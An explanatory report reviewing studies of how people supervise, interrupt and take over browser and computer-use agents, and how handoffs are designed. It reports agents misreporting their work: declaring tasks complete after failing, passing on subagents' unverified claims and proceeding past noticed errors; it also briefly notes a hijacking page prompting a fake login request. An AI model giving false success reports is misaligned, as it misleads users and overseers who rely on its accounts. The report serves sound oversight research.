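Better models should address some of these reasons more than others. A more capable agent will make fewer errors and handle more menus, but it can't know which toothpaste someone buys unless it can get that information. A longer request wouldn't always provide it, since people may not know they have a preference until they see an option that goes against it.

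In the Magentic-UI study by Mozannar and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants got involved because the agent was slow, the most common reason. Seven did so because the agent seemed to have made an error, such as looking up Monday prices when someone had asked for a weekend day, or searching for hotels in a blog post instead of on a travel site. Three liked being able to make decisions themselves, and found it easier to show what they wanted in the browser than to describe it. One was curious about something related to the task and went to look.

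A takeover prompted by the agent's slowness or the user's curiosity doesn't show whether the agent was doing the job correctly. A company that counts every user-initiated takeover as a correction will therefore overstate its agent's error rate, and one that trains its agent to avoid takeovers may discourage people from making their own choices.

A takeover also limits the person to acting on the page in its current state. Four participants in the same study wanted to go back to a step the agent had finished, change it and rerun the task from there, particularly for mistakes that happened while they weren't watching.

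### Signs of a stuck run

Repeated actions are the easiest sign that an agent is stuck. In one Magentic-UI session, the agent kept trying to scroll left on a page that did not scroll that way. Another participant said that seeing the browser made it easier to tell when the agent was becoming repetitive, which they could not have seen with a text-only agent. But an agent that clicks "next" 12 times may be working through pages of results, so the more reliable sign is an action that repeats while the page stays the same.

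A frozen page is harder to interpret because it looks like a slow one. Shome and colleagues watched people use Operator, which could not control some slide-making websites. These stayed frozen for long periods, and Operator did not seem to recognise that it was blocked. One participant said "It just was kind of circling" and regretted not having done more to find the cause.

Long running time is the only sign with published figures. Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI without a person on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on live websites such as Booking.com and Google Maps. Successful runs took a median of 113.9 seconds and failed runs 236.7 seconds. The researchers think the agent was probably trying several approaches in the failed runs.

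The gap is large, but running time alone would still make a poor alarm. The comparison covers 464 successful runs and 99 failed ones, and an alarm at 237 seconds would catch about 50 of the failures. If only one in nine successful runs also took that long, there would be as many false alarms as real ones.

The figures also exclude any gap of more than five minutes between the agent's actions, which normally come about five seconds apart. The researchers removed these gaps to correct for delays caused by running many tests at once. That is sensible in a benchmark, but in ordinary use a gap that long would be one of the clearest signs that something was wrong.

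Later evidence shows the same pattern, but more weakly. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks that researchers had deliberately made harder. In tasks where the agent had to retrace its steps, failed runs were longer than successful ones for five of the six agents that read pages as text, but only by 2.4 steps on average, which a person watching would hardly notice.

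Whether an agent keeps working after a failure also depends on whether the website shows that the task is unfinished. One of the benchmarks Mozannar and colleagues used, WebGames, consists of browser puzzles that display a password when solved. A missing password showed that the puzzle was unsolved, and the agent made a new plan in 52.9% of tasks, roughly the share it failed. Most websites give no such signal, so an agent that has gathered prices from the wrong page can stop promptly and present them as the answer.

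### Failures that people miss

Nearly half of the people who tried Operator and Manus ran into an operational error, and Shome and colleagues report that many users did not notice errors in Operator's browsing. Operator generally froze without an error message or any advice on what to do next. People guessed that the website didn't work with Operator, that their computer's security settings were to blame, or that they had done something wrong themselves. "I didn't realize it was failing," said one, who blamed "my own ignorance of the platform".

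People who blame themselves are unlikely to take over, since they have no reason to think they would do better than the agent. Some participants rated the agent favourably even after it got stuck. Participants probably noticed failures more easily in these sessions than they would at home, because an interviewer regularly asked them what they thought was happening.

Complaints are a poor guide to these failures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 agent users. They found failures at every stage of a task. Agents misread the request or planned badly, clicked the wrong thing, returned inaccurate results and handled errors poorly. Users responded by giving agents narrower tasks, watching them and stepping in, or running them on an isolated system, all of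 which took effort.

The researchers searched Reddit for words such as "mistake" and "fault", so the posts don't measure how common failures are. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed. A user may post about an agent that ordered two drones, but not about one that missed a cheaper flight the user never saw.

To find unnoticed failures, researchers have to check the results themselves. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) checked the results of 12 people using Magentic-UI. These are almost certainly the same sessions as in the earlier Magentic-UI study, now marked for accuracy, because the three tasks match and several of the quotations are identical.

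The person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, excluding those that ran out of time or hit technical problems. They failed 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the list of tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 at the aquarium passes. The marking was generous, since the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

Most of the errors were small and looked plausible. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it instead. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people realised this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

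In the failed pizza order, the agent's log recorded that it had added three items to the basket. The participant read this and believed it, although the basket in the browser beside the log held only two.

Participants who noticed a problem did not always take over, either. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another received five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. That is a reasonable decision for recipes, but it means that a run without a takeover can still contain errors.

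Four of the 12 people mainly checked the final result, and another four looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. Either group would miss the aquarium errors, because a total based on an estimated ticket price looks much like a correct one.

### Supervising an agent on misleading pages

Some websites deliberately make errors more likely by using dark patterns, designs that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that allows data sharing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether supervising an agent protects people from these designs.

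The researchers built 16 websites in the style of popular shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. The researchers did not tell participants the study was about dark patterns.

Participants supervised Operator by watching a recorded video of it doing the task, with its written plan beside the browser. They could pause the video, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement. They could not take the controls, so the study tests how well people spot problems and object to them, but not what they would have done on the page if they had taken over.

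The table gives the share of people who avoided each of the nine patterns where the results differed by more than one person. The last column shows what Operator did in an earlier test without supervision.

| Dark pattern | What the website does | Working alone | Supervising | Operator without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | Selects a harmful option in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked the user |
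| Trick questions | Words a choice confusingly | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked the user |
| Forced disclosure | Presses people to share information | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked the user |
| Hidden information | Disguises relevant details | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked the user |
| Forced registration | Makes an optional account look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked the user |
| Hiding information until late | Slips an extra item into the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
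| Bait and switch | Leads to something other than what it offered | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided it |
| Nagging | Interrupts repeatedly | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses emotive words or images | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided it |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show improvement in ten. Nobody in either condition fell for four of the patterns, including fake countdowns and guilt-inducing buttons. Supervision led to worse results for forced registration and for false claims that other people had chosen a product.

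These percentages come from only ten to 12 people per pattern in each condition. The fall for forced registration, from four of ten people to three of 12, could easily be chance. The rise for bad defaults, from four of 12 to eight of ten, is less likely to be chance.

Much of the improvement may also have come from Operator rather than the people supervising it. In the unsupervised test, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns. Between 91% and 100% of participants avoided those patterns too, but if the videos showed Operator doing the same, participants only had to let the videos play. At the other five, Operator stopped and asked the user, so the outcome depended on the person's judgment, and avoidance ranged from 25% to 82%. On four of these five, people did better than when working alone, but at least half still fell for three of the five.

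Participants often protected themselves by ending the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This worked even when they had not recognised the trick, but it left the task unfinished. Someone able to take over could have unticked the box and handed control back, or might have missed it, as they did when working alone.

Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Participants said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks done alone. Four said they looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the website and thought the bags might be too small.

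Eight people said they switched back and forth between the written plan and the browser, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Guessing left them less attention for the page.

This tunnel vision matters most when the task depends on the person's preferences. Someone following the agent's cursor may well notice that it has clicked the wrong button, but they are unlikely to notice a better product further down the page, where they haven't looked.

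Agents also sometimes recognised a problem without acting on it. When Tang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet without supervision, it noticed a duplicate item in the basket and went to the checkout anyway. Of the people working alone, 70% noticed and corrected a similar extra item.

### Checking the work afterwards

Many people would rather leave an agent running and check its work later. For this purpose, agents usually keep a trace that lists the steps they took, often with explanations and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed errors with Magentic-UI's long trace, so they tried to design a better one.

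They first made three summaries by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots as evidence, and a checklist of everything the answer had to satisfy, followed by the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier sessions, used the summaries to judge finished answers, some right and some wrong.

| Summary | Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | Correct judgments when the answer was right | Average time per answer |
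|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own questions, so some of the difference may come from how hard the questions were. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Six people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

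Sensible steps are weak evidence of a correct result. An agent that books a train for Thursday takes the same steps as one that books it for Friday, so flowcharts of the two runs would look identical unless they showed the date. The checklist shows the date, but it takes longer to use, and some people found it confusing without an account of what the agent had done.

The researchers then combined the checklist with the full trace. Green ticks marked requirements the agent had met, yellow question marks those it could not settle, and red crosses those the evidence contradicted. Clicking a mark opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this design for four and Magentic-UI's ordinary trace for the other four. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

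| Result | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

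People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new design, but they did not find more of them. They accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either design.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people felt noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt might have led them to look again. With the new design, they were about equally confident in both cases. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each design, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

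The ticks are one possible cause. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the person saw a green tick. A real product would probably have the same problem unless something other than the agent checked the work. One participant objected that a tick made the system look "100% confident".

The participants worked for a large technology company, had experience with agents and knew that their job was to look for errors. They could also redo the task themselves in a browser, and many did. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

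### When the agent reports success after failing

Someone who doesn't read the trace will probably rely on the agent's closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses "false success" for cases where an agent says it has completed a task but the system's state shows that it hasn't. In these cases the agent doesn't ask the person to take over, because according to its own report nothing is left to do.

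*StressWeb* (2026) compared how many web tasks agents completed with how many they claimed to have completed. Agents overestimated their success even on unaltered websites. When the researchers disrupted how pages worked, agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, published in September 2026, gives the fullest figures for recent agents. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete at the end of 99–100% of runs, but they had failed in 54–85% of those runs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but had failed in 55% and 58% of those.

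When the two Claude models claimed success, they were wrong about as often as the other four models, but they claimed it less often. They gave a false report in a little over a third of all runs, compared with more than half for the other four. Agents that worked only through the graphical interface claimed success in 38–51% of runs, and were wrong in 65–94% of those. All these rates come from tasks the researchers had made harder, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary task ends with a false report.

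In one failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on Amazon and received a success message that the researchers had forged. It declared the task finished at the fifth step without checking the order's status. A person might well have believed the message too. But the order page would have shown that there was no return, and a person can check it without reading the trace.

Failures may be harder to notice in better agents. *CURA* (2026) compared two computer-use agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent, qwen3.7-plus, completed 290 tasks, and 80.7% of its claims of success were correct, but it never reported failure. The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 113, and only 44.9% of its claims of success were correct, but it reported failure 142 times.

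The stronger agent made fewer false claims of success, 64 compared with 118, so it is still the better choice. But it claimed success in about nine in ten of its 71 failures, while the weaker agent did so in just under half. Waiting for the agent to say that it has failed would therefore work better with the weaker agent. These are only two agents, and something other than ability, such as how each company trained its model, may explain the difference.

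AI companies have begun to measure this problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the unwanted behaviours it found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that when Claude Opus 5 assigns part of its work to other agents, called subagents, it can pass on their claims without verifying them. The person may then receive a false report from an agent that did not do the failed step.

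Agents still fail often enough that it matters whether the person notices. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a test of recent agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on errands involving emails, calendars and receipts. About 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. The test did not cover consumer products such as Muse, which may do better or worse.

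Easy tasks are worth checking too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where some agents read the information in an app, changed nothing and then reported that they had finished. Among agents that announce when they are done, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures. They were more common on easier tasks, because agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration. A run like that is short, contains no loops and ends with a confident message, and people are probably least likely to check easy tasks.

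## Asking for a takeover and handing control back

A takeover can go wrong at any step, even when the agent was right to ask for one. The agent has to reach the person, who may be in another window or another room. The person has to work out what the agent needs them to do, do it in a browser they haven't been watching, and give control back. The agent then has to continue from a page that may have changed.

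Suppose an agent is renewing a parking permit on a city council's website. It has chosen the options on the form when the site asks it to sign in. A good handoff would go like this:

1. The agent gets the person's attention.
2. It explains that it needs them to sign in, and why.
3. It shows how far it has got with the form.
4. It stops acting and gives them the browser.
5. The person signs in, and the software registers that they have finished.
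6. The agent looks at the page again to see what has changed.
7. It carries on with the form.

When the person starts the takeover, the agent doesn't have to get their attention or explain a request, but it still has to do the rest of the handover.

### Getting the person's attention

The main choice in asking for a takeover is how strong the signal should be. A signal that is too weak leaves the task waiting for hours, while one that is too strong makes the person lose their place in their own work and may lead them to turn notifications off.

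Magentic-UI used a weak signal, a red dot that appeared when a task needed input. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, five participants found the dot clear and two found its design confusing, with one person in both groups. They were all sitting in front of Magentic-UI at the time, and someone who has switched to their email can't see a dot inside the agent's window.

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, tested a signal that stays visible while people work on something else. They first surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and observed three people experienced with computer-use agents. Twelve of these people moved to other work while the AI was running, and several kept switching back to check on it. People using computer-use agents often returned long after the agent had finished or got stuck.

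Sidekick is a small window that stays on top of all other windows. It shows a one-sentence summary of what the agent is doing, a picture of the agent's screen and a colour. A separate model compares screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether it worked. The colour changes from green to yellow after more than three errors in a row, to orange after more than six and to red after more than eight. When it turns red, Sidekick pauses the agent.

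In the experiment, 30 people did two-digit sums while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to get two of the 16 entries in each column wrong. People gained one point for a correct sum and three for a correct entry, but lost 12 for a wrong entry. Each person worked in eight-minute sessions, sometimes doing both tasks alone and sometimes using the agent with one of three kinds of feedback.

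| How people followed the agent | Average total score | Average spreadsheet errors |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 115.2 | Not reported |
| Chat log | 148.4 | 2.51 |
| Chat log and a small window with a text summary | 138.6 | 2.32 |
| Chat log and Sidekick | 162.4 | 1.31 |

Sidekick roughly halved errors compared with the chat log. People did about as well on the sums with all three kinds of feedback, and they didn't switch to the agent significantly more often or watch it for longer. The gain in total score over the chat log was not quite significant (p = 0.079).

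The window with only a text summary did no better than the chat log. The window's colour never changed, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine". A status display that looks the same whether the agent is working or failing may be worse than none, because it gives people a reason not to check.

It isn't clear which part of Sidekick helped. Twenty-one participants praised the colours, but two isolated wrong scores in a column shouldn't have been enough to turn the window yellow. People may have caught those in the replay Sidekick shows when they return to the agent. The stakes were also artificial. In pilot sessions with smaller penalties, people overlooked the agent's errors, so the researchers raised the penalties to give participants a reason to check.

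*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a request's prominence should match how much harm a delay would do. A question that can wait should stay quietly available, and an urgent one should get a stronger signal. This is a position paper with a prototype, Orvlet, and it reports no user study. Orvlet puts the agent's question at the edge of the screen and leaves it there until the person reads or dismisses it. It doesn't move the keyboard focus to the question, which is a sensible precaution. If a takeover window took the focus, someone halfway through a private email could type the rest of it into the website the agent was using.

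For the parking permit, how much a delay matters depends mostly on the website. If the form expires after 20 minutes, a notification on the person's phone is justified. If the council saves drafts, the request can wait until the person next looks at the agent.

Several tasks may also need help at once. Jin and colleagues point out that grouping the requests means fewer interruptions but can delay an urgent one. They leave this problem open. Their examples are music, clocks and share prices, where a late response does little harm.

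### Saying what the person has to do

Here are two ways to ask for the council sign-in. Both are invented examples, not text from a real product.

- **Poor:** "Action required. Take over to continue."
- **Better:** "Please sign in to your council account so that I can renew your parking permit. I've chosen a 12-month permit for your current car, and I haven't submitted or paid for anything. When you've signed in, press 'Give back control' and I'll finish the form. I'll check with you before paying."

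The poor request leaves out what to do, how long it will take and who does the rest. Someone could reasonably conclude that they have to complete the form, as some users did when Operator asked them to sign in to Google Slides. The better request asks for one small job and explains what happens afterwards. It also mentions the 12-month permit, so someone who wanted six months can object before going any further.

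The better request is longer, and a phone notification might cut it off after the first sentence, so that sentence has to contain the action and the reason. The software rather than the model should also display the website's address, because a malicious page that hijacks the agent could make it write an equally polite request to log in on a fake page.

A designer also has to decide whether the agent should ask for everything at once. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study preferred several questions in one interruption, which works if the agent can predict what it will need. On the council's site, it could ask the person to sign in and check the car's registration in the same visit, but it may not predict that the council will also require proof of address.

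### Showing where the task stands

Someone who returns after half an hour needs to know what the agent has done before they can safely act on the page. In the Magentic-UI study, four participants found it easy to pick up a running task and two found it hard. One of the four relied on the summary of each step and opened the details when they got lost. One of the others said that if they missed the moment, "it's hard for me to go back". Two participants suggested a summary of the current state of every task.

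Sidekick's replay combines spoken narration with screenshots of the agent's actions, and the agent stays paused during the replay. Afterwards, colours on the screen show which actions were recent. Some participants found this too much, and one preferred the simpler chat log. Someone taking over a half-finished spreadsheet might need a replay, but someone who only has to type a password probably doesn't.

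A summary written by the agent can repeat the agent's mistakes, as Magentic-UI's log did about the pizza basket. Showing the live page beside the summary lets the person check it, though they may not do so.

### People who cannot see the screen

Most of these designs rely on colours, screenshots or a live view of the browser, which are of little help to blind people. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave a browsing agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week and collected 638 requests. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the request left a choice open, such as a travel date or which of several equally cheap drinks to buy, and the agent made it without asking.

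Follow-up interviews found that participants never realised they had a choice in 95% of such cases. The interviews apparently covered only 12 of these tasks, and no whole number out of 12 gives 95%, so the figure is best read as "nearly always". A sighted person might have noticed the other drinks on the page and taken over, but these participants had no reason to.

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that stops when it finds a choice the person hasn't made. It plays a distinctive tone, describes the options and offers labelled buttons and text fields that work with a screen reader, which is software that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display. The person makes the choice in Morae's own panel and the agent does the clicking, which avoids a takeover.

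Ten other blind or low-vision people compared Morae with Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent Morae is based on, using shopping, calendar and document tasks. On average they completed 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. Morae was slower, at 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI, mainly because people were making decisions that the other agents made for them.

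The comparison probably favours Morae, because the tasks came from a set in which half had an unclear choice. In a separate test without participants, Morae succeeded on 65.6% of the tasks that required a pause, compared with 50.8% for Operator. On tasks that didn't require one, Operator succeeded more often, with 55.5% to Morae's 44.8%. About 60% of Morae's pauses came at the right point, and the rest were too early or unnecessary.

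Takeovers themselves are harder to make accessible. Peng and colleagues report that participants couldn't check results with their own screen readers because Operator relayed its remote browser as pictures. Even after a clear request to sign in, a blind person could face a picture of a login page, in which their screen reader can't find the password field.

*HIDAgent* (2026) includes a prototype that might help. It repeatedly takes screenshots of another device, detects the buttons and text, and builds a web page with the same elements for the person's screen reader. The prototype sends clicks and typing on that page to the device. The copy can fall out of date, which is a serious drawback when someone is entering a password. An agent in the person's own browser avoids the problem, because the screen reader can read the page directly.

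Blind users are fairly consistent about what they want to hear at a handoff. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used a desktop agent for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands. One wanted the agent to "tell me where I am, what options are available" and what to do next. Another wanted it to ask before clicking anything important. Some avoided using the agent for banking or passwords, so a sign-in request might end the task for them.

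### Passing control

The agent may already have chosen its next click when the person takes control. If that click goes through a second later, it could submit the form or move the cursor out of the password box. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a research system that guards against this by numbering the stages of a task. When the person pauses the agent and changes something, the number goes up. TaskVM then discards any action the agent prepared under the old number, though it can't call back a click it has already sent.

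A person and an agent are more likely to get in each other's way when they share a computer. In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) released software for agents that run on people's own machines. Where possible, the agent works in background windows and leaves the person's pointer alone. It is supposed to coordinate with the person before using the mouse or keyboard in the window they are using.

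The person also needs to see who is in control. Magentic-UI displays a notice while the person is using its browser. Without such a notice, people may wait for an agent that has already stopped.

### Knowing when the person has finished

The software can wait for the person to signal that they are done, or try to detect it. CowPilot used a "resume" button, and Magentic-UI resumes when the person sends a message. People may forget to give the signal. For example, someone might sign in to the council's site, see their account page, assume the agent has noticed and close the laptop.

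Automatic detection avoids this but can resume too early. If the agent restarts as soon as the site accepts the password, it may start clicking while the person is still copying a code from their phone. A timer that waits for typing to stop can also resume too early, because the person may have stopped to look for their phone.

The person may also have finished the whole task. CowPilot's testers often kept control to the end, and an agent that treats the person's silence as a handback could renew the permit a second time. A reasonable compromise is to let the page trigger a question, such as "You seem to be signed in. Shall I carry on?", and to do nothing until the person answers. This adds a click, but that is a much smaller problem than a duplicate payment.

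### Reading the page again

After the person hands control back, the agent's last screenshot is out of date. A button may have moved, or the form may have reloaded with an error message at the top. Zhou and colleagues warn that an agent on a shared computer must not assume it caused every change it sees, and that a screen position can become wrong before the agent acts on it.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes checks for this kind of problem. Before a click, a model compares the current screen with the one the agent used to choose the click, and checks whether the target is still there, is now covered or has been greyed out. After the click, it checks whether the action had the intended effect. The checks apply to any change on the screen, and changes are almost certain during a takeover.

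A fresh screenshot doesn't explain why the page changed. Suppose the agent had selected a 12-month permit and the form now shows six months. The person may have chosen six months while signed in, or the website may have reset the form to its default after the login. The screenshot would look the same either way. If the agent guesses wrong, it will either undo the person's choice or buy the wrong permit.

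Software can get the missing information in several ways, each with a cost:

- **Ask the person to describe what they did.** Magentic-UI's notice asks them to tell the agent about any changes. This is simple, but someone who signed in and also corrected a postcode may mention only the sign-in.
- **Record what they did.** CowPilot's log did this, but such a log conflicts with a promise like OpenAI's not to collect what people enter during a takeover.
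- **Compare the page before and after, and ask about differences.** TaskVM shows the value the person wants, the values the agent must leave alone and the value currently on the screen. If something else has changed a value, it marks a conflict for the person to settle. This takes longer and covers only what the software can see.

During a sign-in, the software could record which fields changed but not what the person typed into them. Alternatively, it could pause recording only while the cursor is in a password or code field, though it would then have to recognise those fields reliably.

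People also expect the agent to act on what they tell it. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study were disappointed that the agent didn't incorporate their changes to its plan. One said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

The agent also needs to remember its task. The software from Zhou and colleagues keeps the agent's program, its variables and the task history while the person signs in, so that the agent doesn't have to start again. The saved values need checking too, because if the agent stored the price of a 12-month permit before the takeover, it could later ask the person to approve a total that no longer applies. If the sign-in failed, the agent should say so before it asks again, or the person will think the first request has come back.

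### Whether explicit controls help people recover

Yang and colleagues tested whether explicit controls make people feel more able to put things right. Thirty-seven people, mostly students and researchers, used both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. TaskVM let them edit the values they wanted, save checkpoints and roll the task back to an earlier point. In the chat interface, they watched the agent's screen and typed instructions.

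The tasks involved office work, scheduling, customer records and messages. Partway through each task, something went wrong or changed, such as a simulated colleague editing a record. The participant then had to fix some details while leaving others alone. The agent's run was prerecorded, so its actions and mistakes were the same with either interface. If a participant did something the script didn't allow for, an operator steered them back.

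| Measure | Chat | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control over recovery, out of 7 | 4.63 | 5.56 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.36 | 5.54 |
| Successful interventions, judged at the time | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Successful interventions, judged at the end of the task | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Median time to intervene | 65.7 seconds | 85.3 seconds |
| Rollbacks | 4, by 2 people | 17, by 11 people |

Participants felt more in control with TaskVM. The agent did the same thing both times, so a better agent can't be the reason. The clearest gain was in feeling able to stop and redirect the agent, which rose from 4.43 to 5.68. The difference in time to intervene could easily be due to chance.

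People succeeded exactly as often with the chat as with TaskVM, so the study doesn't show that they recovered better with TaskVM. The researchers treat the equal rates as a check on the set-up, not as a result. Strangely, at the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Something in the schedule, such as which tasks each person received with which interface, may have decided the outcome.

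A stronger feeling of control is welcome if the control is real, but otherwise people may check less carefully. When participants answered questions about what had changed, they were about 70% confident with both interfaces. They got everything right in 12 of 21 cases with TaskVM and 9 of 20 with the chat, too few cases to tell whether accuracy differed between the interfaces.

The rollbacks are better evidence that people wanted the controls, because 13 of the 17 happened in tasks whose script didn't call for an undo. In separate automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six attempts, while two ordinary agents failed in all eight of theirs. TaskVM also labels actions it can't undo, such as a completed payment, so that people don't count on a rollback that won't work.

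TaskVM differed from the chat in so many ways that the study can't show which feature raised the ratings. The researchers also wrote the four questions about recovery themselves. Participants mostly steered the agent by editing values or sending messages, so the results are limited evidence about taking over the browser itself. Yang and colleagues leave the handoff at a CAPTCHA to future work.

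## Takeovers the agent asks for compared with those the person starts

A well-designed handoff helps only if the agent or the person starts it at the right time. They notice different things, so they miss different moments when a handoff is needed.

| | The agent asks | The person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | The agent reaches a step it may not do, can't do or is unsure about | The person sees a mistake, gets tired of waiting or wants to make a choice |
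| What the person must do beforehand | Be reachable, and respond before the page expires | Watch the run, or check on it often enough |
| Needless takeover | The agent calls the person back for a step it could have done | The person interrupts an agent that was about to get it right |
| Missed moment | The agent carries on where it should have stopped | The person is looking elsewhere, or sees the mistake without recognising it |

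Suppose an agent is ordering a birthday cake while its user is in a meeting. If it stops at the payment page and asks the user to take over, they can pay from their phone in a minute. But if it has picked the wrong delivery date without noticing, it won't ask for help, and the user isn't watching to step in. A product needs both kinds of takeover, because the agent can ask for help when the user isn't watching, and a user who is watching can catch mistakes the agent misses.

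Users notice and resent needless requests to take over, but they often don't notice when the agent should have asked and didn't. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) recommends keeping non-urgent interruptions to a minimum, because people have little tolerance for them, and always giving people a way to override the agent. Complaints will reinforce only the first recommendation, so a company that adjusts its agent in response to them will probably end up with one that asks too seldom.

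People who can't see the page have fewer chances to step in without being asked. Blind users in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues wanted the agent to confirm its assumptions when a task was ambiguous, consequential or hard to verify.

Both kinds of takeover can still share an interface. Jin and colleagues propose that people should reach the same view of the running task whether they are responding to an agent's request or checking in on their own. There, they can see the task's state, change the goal or act directly.

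### Rules for types of step

Most commercial agents ask the person to take over when they reach something on a list. Operator's list includes logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. The main strength of this rule is that it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, since even a confident agent shouldn't type in someone's card number. Users can also learn the list, and a company can test it on a few hundred pages.

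But a list can only describe types of steps, and the same type of step can be harmless or serious. Magentic-UI's action guard, which sorts actions by whether they can be undone, annoyed half of its users by asking before it added things to a cart. A list also doesn't catch a click that reveals a union membership, because that click looks like any other, and it doesn't catch a wrong delivery date.

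Needless requests can outnumber useful ones even under a fairly accurate rule, because the moments that call for a person are rare. For *InquireMobile*, Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025) collected 80,345 screenshots by having people wander through apps on real phones. Annotators kept 975 of them, about one in 82, on which an agent would need a person, such as login or payment pages. This isn't the rate in ordinary tasks, because people with a shopping list reach checkouts more often than people who wander. But on these screenshots, a rule that caught all 975 and wrongly stopped the agent on 5% of the others would produce about four needless requests for every useful one.

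### Asking only after other attempts fail

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype, uses a written instruction to decide when to ask the user for help. A lead model called the Orchestrator directs separate agents for browsing, writing code and handling files. After every round, it records whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs to change, and which agent should act next. Mozannar and colleagues put the user on the same list of agents, with a description like the others. To ask for help, the Orchestrator assigns the user a step, as it would the browsing agent.

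Under the description of the user that the Orchestrator is given, it can ask the user to clarify a task, help when it is stuck, or complete a CAPTCHA, but it should first do its best with the other agents. A builder can therefore make the agent ask more or less often by rewriting a sentence, without any training. The instruction also covers an agent that is stuck on an ordinary page, which a list of steps can't.

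The instruction works only if the Orchestrator detects that it has failed. An agent that finds the wrong price and doesn't detect the error will never ask for help. Trying first is also a poor policy for steps that can't be undone, so Magentic-UI needs the action guard too.

It may also lead the agent to ask too few questions at the start of a task. Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted it to ask more when their request was vague. One, who was looking for restaurants, would have liked questions about their budget and whether they were vegan. An agent that doesn't ask could recommend a steakhouse to a vegan without detecting any failure.

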